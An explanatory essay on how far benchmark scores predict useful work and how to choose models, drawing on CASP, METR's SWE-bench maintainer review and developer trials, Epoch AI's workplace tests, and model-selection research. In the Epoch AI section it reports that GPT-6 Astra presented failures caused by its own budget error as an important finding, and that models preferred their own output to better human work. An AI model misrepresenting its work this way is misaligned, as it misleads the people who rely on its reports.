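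Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, addressed the instability with software that shows how stable each rank is. *Metrics Reloaded* (2024), a set of guidelines from a large group of imaging researchers including Maier-Hein, addresses the mismatch. Under these guidelines, users describe the problem before choosing a metric. They specify the size of the structures, whether missing one is worse than a false alarm, and whether exact boundaries matter. In the tumour example, they would count the tumours found as well as measure the overlap. The guidelines can't settle which error is worse, since that depends on the treatment.

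### Why protein structure prediction worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take years. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested every two years how well computers can predict these shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 won in 2020. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score as 244, against 92 for the next group, measured in standard deviations above the average entry.

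This lead carried over into practice. In *AlphaFold two years on*, Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), who work for Google DeepMind, describe how biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to speed up experiments and build new tools. Independent structural biologists also consider it important. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, write that it changed their field dramatically.

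CASP's design explains much of this. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found or are about to find, but have not published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequences and have three weeks to answer. They can't train or tune their methods on the answers, and they face the same task as a biologist with a new protein. The targets are also harder on average than a randomly chosen new structure, so a good score is unlikely to come from easy cases.

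The main metric, GDT_TS, is also close to what biologists care about. It lines up the predicted and true shapes and averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is about the width of an atom). If these are 60, 85, 97 and 100%, the score is 85.5%. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold2 averaged 88% on 96 targets, with a typical position error of about 1.5 ångströms. The score was useful as well as the rank, because biologists would have had little use for a winner that led by the same margin but put most amino acids 10 ångströms out of place.

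Researchers have also checked the predictions against evidence other than the official answers. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares them with raw data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method for finding a protein's shape. For two of three competition targets, AlphaFold2's predictions fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' own structures. One prediction also helped researchers correct an experimental structure.

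For the third target, a flexible protein, AlphaFold2's prediction fitted the data worse than the experimental structure did. A score based on a single reference shape gives little information about how a protein moves, so biologists who study that movement still need experiments.

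## Does a higher score mean more useful work?

CASP's organisers can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. Most paid work has no such answer key, and the person who has to use the work, such as an editor, a client or a colleague, judges it. Benchmarks for language model agents usually replace this person with an automatic check, so a higher score means more useful work only to the extent that the check agrees with the person's judgement.

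### Code that passes the tests

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved if the model's code passes hidden tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to add it to the official code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared these two kinds of judgement on the benchmark, which OpenAI had abandoned a month earlier.

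METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and models pass the tests on them about as often as on the full set. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same tasks and the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and asked them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

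The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all 47 were already part of the official code. Acceptance is partly a matter of taste, so METR used the human rate as the baseline:

adjusted acceptance = (share of tasks with an accepted change) / 0.68

So if the maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and produced an acceptable change on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

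These figures count every change that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, METR showed the maintainers 31 failed changes on 27 tasks. The maintainers would accept a failed change on only one of those tasks.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's margins don't include. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, but it would be substantial in both cases.

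METR points out that the comparison with humans isn't entirely fair to the models. Programmers can usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human changes. But minor quibbles don't explain the gap. METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The models' adjusted rates were still only about half their benchmark scores.

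### Why maintainers rejected working code

Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who needs a script to run once can ignore bad style, but a maintainer may have to read and modify the code for years.

A new model's gain in test passes didn't always match its improvement in practice. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly more of its changes. Most of its progress was in changes that now passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on just three more tasks than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

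The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so there is no fixed rate for converting a score into accepted work, even within one benchmark.

### The order of the models

A gap in levels doesn't imply a change in order, and METR says explicitly that it isn't advising against using benchmarks to compare models.

METR's estimates allow a rough comparison of the rankings. For each model, METR fitted a curve to the success rate on tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a human would need. It then found the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

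| Model | Tasks passed, by the tests | Task length at 50% success, by the tests | Task length at 50% success, by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns of task lengths. Of the ten pairs of models, six keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.3. GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, and METR found its code substantially worse in quality than the Claude models' code.

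This is weak evidence that rankings fail to transfer, much weaker than the evidence that performance drops. It covers only five models, three of which scored within three tasks of each other on the tests. METR also warns that the estimated lengths are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary enough in length.

The evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than the benchmark score is also weak. The score rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the score.

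Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models have scored far higher on the benchmark. The gap may have grown or shrunk since then, so it would be a mistake to subtract 24 points from a current model's score.

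### Does AI save programmers time?

Even an accepted change saves no time if getting it takes longer than writing the code by hand. METR tested this in a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, and the developers took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement.

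The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a developer needs H minutes to do a task by hand, and r minutes to give it to a model and review the result. If the result is acceptable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again by hand, the expected time is

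r + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if p is greater than r/H. If a task takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes to delegate and review, delegating it saves time on average only if the model succeeds in more than a third of attempts.

| Success rate used | p | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score in the maintainer study | 58% | 45 minutes |
| Average acceptance rate, adjusted | 33% | 60 minutes |
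| Average acceptance rate, unadjusted | 23% | 66 minutes |

The calculation gives a time saving of a quarter with the benchmark score, but no saving or a small loss with the acceptance rates. It is too pessimistic in one respect, because a rejected change often contains something useful. It also ignores differences in review time between models. Five more minutes of reading per attempt would cancel out eight percentage points of extra success, so a model that scores higher but writes messier code could save less time.

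The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In February 2026, METR published results from a larger follow-up. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part rather than do some tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

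Benchmark scores rose a great deal between the two trials, so the results at least changed in the expected direction. But two trials aren't enough to establish how much time a given gain in score saves, particularly when the participants, their tools and their willingness to work without AI also changed.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Automatic tests can check code, though incompletely, but a person has to judge a chart or a research plan. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes to do this systematically by picking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well a model does them, and repeating this as models improve.

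Epoch AI then tried this on a larger scale. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

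*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Graders checked the models' results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put far too much into one chart.

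The staff had dropped another task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, a small but direct example of better performance leading to useful work.

A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

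### How two tied models came out 17 points apart

Models with different strengths can get the same total on an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led partly because of a record 170 on mathematics, but it trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch AI's tasks include building data tools but not solving hard mathematics problems, so strength in mathematics would raise a model's index more than its score on the tasks.

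These different strengths can't be the full explanation, because the earlier versions had them too and still tied at 65% on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead in later index figures from Mantell and Stewart, at 169 to 166. By November the index lead had gone, and Claude Fable led by 17 points on the tasks. The newer Claude may have improved at things the index barely covers, such as choosing what to put in a report. In the November research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, and few benchmarks would penalise this.

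Chance may also have contributed, since an average over a handful of tasks is rough. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a lead of 17 points would be fairly solid. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the lead would be less than two standard errors.

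More tasks from Epoch AI would reduce this noise, but they would still reflect one employer's idea of a good chart or research plan. Another test based on professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised partners, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, so a law firm and a software company could reasonably prefer different models even if both fully trusted this benchmark.

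The index is much more useful to a buyer when the gap between models is large, which is also when benchmarks tend to agree with each other. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the best closed models on benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart report that these models struggled even with Epoch AI's well-defined tasks.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Many benchmarks for open-ended tasks use a language model for grading because human grading is slow and expensive. If that model has the same preferences as the models it grades, their scores could rise without their work becoming more useful to people.

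### From an average score to a finished task

A model can meet most of a benchmark's requirements and still fully complete few of its tasks. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from multi-week office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

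If a task has k requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it meets them all with probability pᵏ.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Real failures tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so more tasks are completed perfectly than this formula predicts. But the formula still explains why a gain in the average score can have very different effects. With 20 requirements per task, going from 65% to 82% adds about two finished tasks in a hundred, while going from 95% to 99% adds 46.

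For someone who plans to correct the output anyway, the first of these gains is more useful than it looks, because the number of faults in a task with 20 requirements falls from seven to between three and four. They still have to find these faults, and a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's budget error is easy to miss in a report that otherwise looks finished.

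## Should one choose from a leaderboard or test on one's own data?

Two models with almost the same index score were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work, which Epoch AI learned only because its staff graded the results. Few people can test every candidate that thoroughly. How much testing is worth the effort depends on how much they could lose by just taking the top model on the leaderboard.

### Regret

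Regret is how much worse the chosen method performs on one's own task than the best available method. A rank correlation can be a poor guide to regret. Suppose a leaderboard ranks five methods from A to E, and two users with different datasets both choose A.

| | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Accuracy on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 84% |
| B | 90.2% | 92% |
| C | 90.1% | 83% |
| D | 90.4% | 82% |
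| E | 90.3% | 81% |
| Kendall's tau with the leaderboard | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Regret from choosing A | 0.4 points | 8 points |

The leaderboard order is nearly reversed on dataset 1, but the first user loses almost no accuracy by choosing from it. The second user makes twice as many errors as necessary, even though only one pair of models has switched order on dataset 2.

For this reason, Renggli, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2020) argue in *Which Model to Transfer?* for judging selection rules by regret. They also divide regret by the chosen method's error rate to get the share of its errors that the best method would have avoided. This relative regret is 4% on dataset 1 and 50% on dataset 2.

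### The leader or a quick local test

Renggli and colleagues compared two ways of picking an image network to fine-tune. The first was to take the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy. The second was to run a quick local test, which involved freezing each network, training a simple classifier on its features with the user's pictures, and taking the network with the best result. To measure each method's regret, meaning how far its pick fell short of the best available network, they fine-tuned all 46 networks on each of 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled pictures per task.

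Which rule worked better depended on the networks available. Among 15 networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet leader was the best choice on 12 of the 19 tasks, and fine-tuning the top two on ImageNet found the best network on 17. The quick test didn't pick the best network on any task, and on six tasks it ranked the best one last or next to last. Renggli and colleagues see no obvious reason for this. It may be because techniques such as label smoothing harm a network's frozen features but matter much less after fine-tuning, an effect Kornblith and colleagues described.

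The result was different when the choice included specialists, networks trained on a narrow subject such as plants. One can't tell from ImageNet accuracy which specialist suits a task. In the two pools where specialists mattered most, the ImageNet rule had a relative regret above 25% on 30% of the tasks, and the quick test usually did better. When the choice was among all 46 networks, the two rules did about equally well.

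Renggli and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning two networks, the one ranked first on the leaderboard and the one ranked first by the quick test, and keeping the better one. When all 46 networks were available, this clearly beat fine-tuning the quick test's top two. The networks are old, but the reasoning still applies because the two rankings tend to fail on different tasks.

### Transferability scores

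Researchers have developed many transferability scores as alternatives to the quick test. The user runs each pretrained model once over some labelled examples from the target task and records the features it produces. A formula then rates how well these features fit the labels. LogME, a widely used score, measures how probable the labels are under simple linear models built on the features.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the usual test of transferability scores. It has 11 image networks, seven of which are ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes. They ranked the networks once, mainly by size, and used that ranking for every dataset. Its average agreement with the true order was 0.91, by a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six transferability scores. Always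 choosing the largest ResNet would have picked the best network on eight of the ten datasets.

The fixed order may have benefited from hindsight. It puts Inception v3 ninth, below ResNet-50, although Inception v3 has the higher ImageNet accuracy in Renggli and colleagues' list. But that doesn't make the transferability scores reliable. When Singh, Hess and Vanschoren removed the larger versions and kept one network per design, all the scores fell below 0.6 on every dataset but two. The usual test is easy because the ranking depends mostly on network size, and the scores are unreliable in the harder case where a user would need them. The gap between two networks' scores is also a poor guide to the difference in their accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, the same LogME gap corresponded to an accuracy gap of 0.5 points for one pair of networks and 2.5 for another.

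*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) tests 23 models on 14 tasks with three-dimensional scans, and no model is among the top three on every task. The paper also tests InsightRank, a new score for predicting which models will do best on a task. When the task was to outline structures in a scan, the best model on InsightRank's three-model shortlists performed nearly as well as the best model available. But when the task was to classify a whole scan or predict a number from it, the shortlists never included the best model.

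### Choosing without running any model

Some methods choose a model using only a description of the task. *LOVM* had a language model write captions for the pictures a user might have, and checked how well each of 35 vision-language models handled the captions. For each of 23 datasets, it counted how many of the five best models a method placed in its top five.

| Method | Correct models, out of 115 |
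|---|---|
| Captions and other text scores | 29 to 31 |
| ImageNet ranking | 58 |
| Best combination of both | 62 |

The text scores alone did far worse than the ImageNet ranking, and adding them to that ranking gained four correct models out of 115. This was an interesting start for 2023, but a user would have lost little by ignoring the captions.

In *MODELLENS*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) collected 1.62 million public leaderboard results for about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. They trained a system, ModelLens, to predict how models will rank on a new dataset from the dataset's description, the metric, and facts about the models such as their size and family. The table shows its results on 609 datasets not used in training.

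| Method | Weighted tau | Best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ModelLens | 0.75 | 27% |
| ZAP, an earlier predictor | 0.25 | 6% |
| Task2Vec, which copies rankings from similar datasets | 0.23 | 1% |
| Largest model first | 0.06 | 4% |
| Most downloaded model first | −0.10 | 2% |

Another count in the same paper gives 32% instead of 27%. Either way, ModelLens misses the best model on more than two thirds of new datasets. Without figures for regret, it isn't clear how much worse its choices perform than the best model.

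Cai and colleagues don't test simply choosing the top model on the most relevant leaderboard. Task2Vec is the closest method they test, but it is probably at a disadvantage in their study because similar datasets often have results for different models. In Renggli and colleagues' study, where every network had a result on every task, the top ImageNet network did as well as Task2Vec's choice or slightly better on most tasks.

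One of Cai and colleagues' own checks suggests that switching to newer versions of the same models can bring most of the benefit of using ModelLens. They took a program that sends each question to one of six language models and replaced those models with ones that ModelLens recommended. On a set of real search questions, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 38.8% to 52.4%. Replacing each old model with the newest release of the same family and similar size, where one existed, raised it to 50.8%, nearly nine tenths of the gain. However, ModelLens chose smaller models overall, which would be cheaper to run.

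ModelLens also ranks models from new families poorly. When Cai and colleagues removed 13 modern families, including Llama and Qwen, from the training data, the weighted tau for ranking their members fell from 0.16 to −0.08. Its shortlists of ten remained nearly as good, so it is better suited to shortlisting models than to picking the best one.

### What internal data change

The German public sector benchmark *MÖVE* directly measures what an organisation learns by adding its own data. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used it to test 39 language models for the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei. For two tasks, they ranked the models once on public datasets alone and once on those datasets plus internal ones they had built to resemble administrative work.

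| Task | Spearman's rho | Average change in rank | Models that moved five places or more | Models in both top tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 0.914 | 3.5 | 12 | 7 |
| Answering questions | 0.877 | 4.2 | 16 | 6 |

The correlations look high, but the public datasets are part of both rankings. In the summarising task, two of the four datasets are public and all four have equal weight. If the public and internal halves vary equally and have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between the public half and the average of both is

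√((1 + r) / 2)

A value of 0.914 then corresponds to an r of only about 0.67, so the public datasets would have been a much less accurate guide to an office's own documents than they appear in the table.

Some of the disagreement is noise, since one of the internal datasets has only 40 documents. Dalerci and colleagues point out that including the internal data significantly changed the scores of 30 models in summarising and 23 in answering questions. But the scores may have changed only because the internal documents are harder or easier for every model, so this isn't evidence that the models' ranking changed.

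They don't report regret, and it may well have been small for question answering. Sixteen of the 39 models were statistically indistinguishable from the leader on that task, so an office could have chosen among them by price or energy use. But one model was clearly ahead in summarising.

The wording of the prompt also affected the rankings. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 of the models three different prompts for summarising EU legal documents. The overall rankings under different prompts had an average tau of 0.68, so about 84% of pairs of models kept their order. Anyone testing models on their own documents should therefore use the prompt they plan to use in practice.

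### How many labelled items a local test needs

Suppose two methods differ by d in true accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a share D of the items. By the paired formula used earlier for benchmark leads, the standard error of the measured difference on n items is

SE = √((D − d²) / n)

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference varies around the true one, so to pass this threshold in 80% of samples, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting d = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

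n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

If two models differ by 3 points and disagree on 15% of items, the test needs 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,300 labelled items.

| True difference | Items needed if D is 15% | Items needed if D is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |

These numbers would discourage most ecologists, but they apply to a researcher who needs significant evidence to publish a claim that one method is better. A user who must pick one of the two anyway can take whichever scores higher. In the 3-point example, the chance of picking the better method is Φ(d / SE), and the expected regret is the chance of picking the wrong one times 3 points.

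| Labelled items | Chance of picking the better method | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 78% | 0.7 points |
| 300 | 91% | 0.3 points |
| 1,300 | over 99% | under 0.01 points |

The first few hundred labels bring most of the benefit of testing on one's own data. If two methods differed by only 1 point, a test on 300 items would identify the better one just 67% of the time, but the expected regret would be about 0.3 points, because a wrong choice would lose only 1 point.

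### Labelling the most informative items

Users can reduce the work further by labelling only items that help to separate the candidates. If every model gives the same answer for a photograph, its true label can't change their order. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, built a method called CODA on this idea:

1. All the candidates label all the items. Their consensus serves as a provisional answer key, from which CODA estimates what kinds of mistakes each model makes.
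2. CODA calculates the probability that each model is the best one.
3. It finds the item whose true label should reduce the uncertainty about the best model most, and asks a person to label it.
4. It updates its estimates and repeats the last two steps.

In 26 tests with images and text, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one point of the best, and fewer than 100 more than 80% of the time. So few labels were enough partly because many of the candidates differed by much more than 3 points, and partly because any model within a point of the best counted as a success.

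CODA did worse than random labelling on some tasks. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its total regret over the first 100 labels was six times as high. Kay and colleagues attribute this to CODA's assumption that the two categories were more balanced than they were. It eventually chose a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. An ecologist looking for a rare moth could have the same problem. CODA also doesn't choose items at random, so the user can't treat their error rate as that of the whole collection or use them to correct a count.

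Researchers are now extending the approach to language models, whose answers are often free text. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) proposes annotating those of a user's queries that are expected to reveal the most about which model is best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) handles queries that arrive one at a time, and reports regret up to 2.5 times lower than that of the best competing method.

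### A procedure

The evidence supports a procedure that uses leaderboards to narrow the choice and local data to make it.

1. **Choose the measure first.** It should be the quantity that matters, such as the error in a moth count or the number of false alarms per shift. It also helps to decide how small a difference would be too small to matter.
2. **Draw up a shortlist of three to five methods.** The best sources are benchmarks with similar data, a similar number of categories and a similar amount of training data. The leader of a general benchmark deserves a place, and so does the winner of a quick local test, because each can catch what the other misses.
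3. **Add a simple baseline.** This can be the tool already in use or a crude rule. In the gene experiments, adding up two separate effects beat every neural network.
4. **Tune all the candidates equally.** Several published leads vanished when researchers did this. Anyone who plans to fine-tune the chosen model should fine-tune every candidate before comparing them, as in the train-before-test studies of language models.
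5. **Compare them on the same items, split as in real use.** If the model will work at new sites or on later data, the test items should come from sites or dates that are absent from the training data.
6. **Keep a final random sample untouched until the choice is made.** Then run only the winner and the baseline on it, once.

The last step is necessary because luck inflates the winner's score, just as it does on a leaderboard. If five candidates were each 90% accurate and made independent errors, the highest score on 300 items would average about 2 percentage points above their true accuracy. A final sample of 500 items would estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about 2.6 points. One can also use the same sample to correct a count for the classifier's errors.

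### When a leaderboard is enough

A local test isn't always worth the effort. Suppose two methods differ by 3 points of accuracy on a user's task, and the leaderboard has a 75% chance of pointing to the better one. Choosing from the leaderboard then loses an average of 0.75 points, compared with 0.27 for choosing with a local test on 300 items. Labelling 300 photographs by hand for the test would prevent about 50 wrong labels on average in a collection of 10,000, and about 4,800 in a collection of a million.

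For a smaller job, picking the top method on a leaderboard is good enough. The same is true if one method leads by a wide margin on several benchmarks close to the task, or if the leading methods all do the user's kind of work well enough that any of them would serve. Relying on the leaderboard is also safer when mistakes do little harm and the user can easily switch later, as with a language model for drafting emails.

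Anyone who must state an error rate needs to test on their own data, even when choosing a model is easy, because scores can fall substantially while the ranking of models holds. This happened when Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new images.
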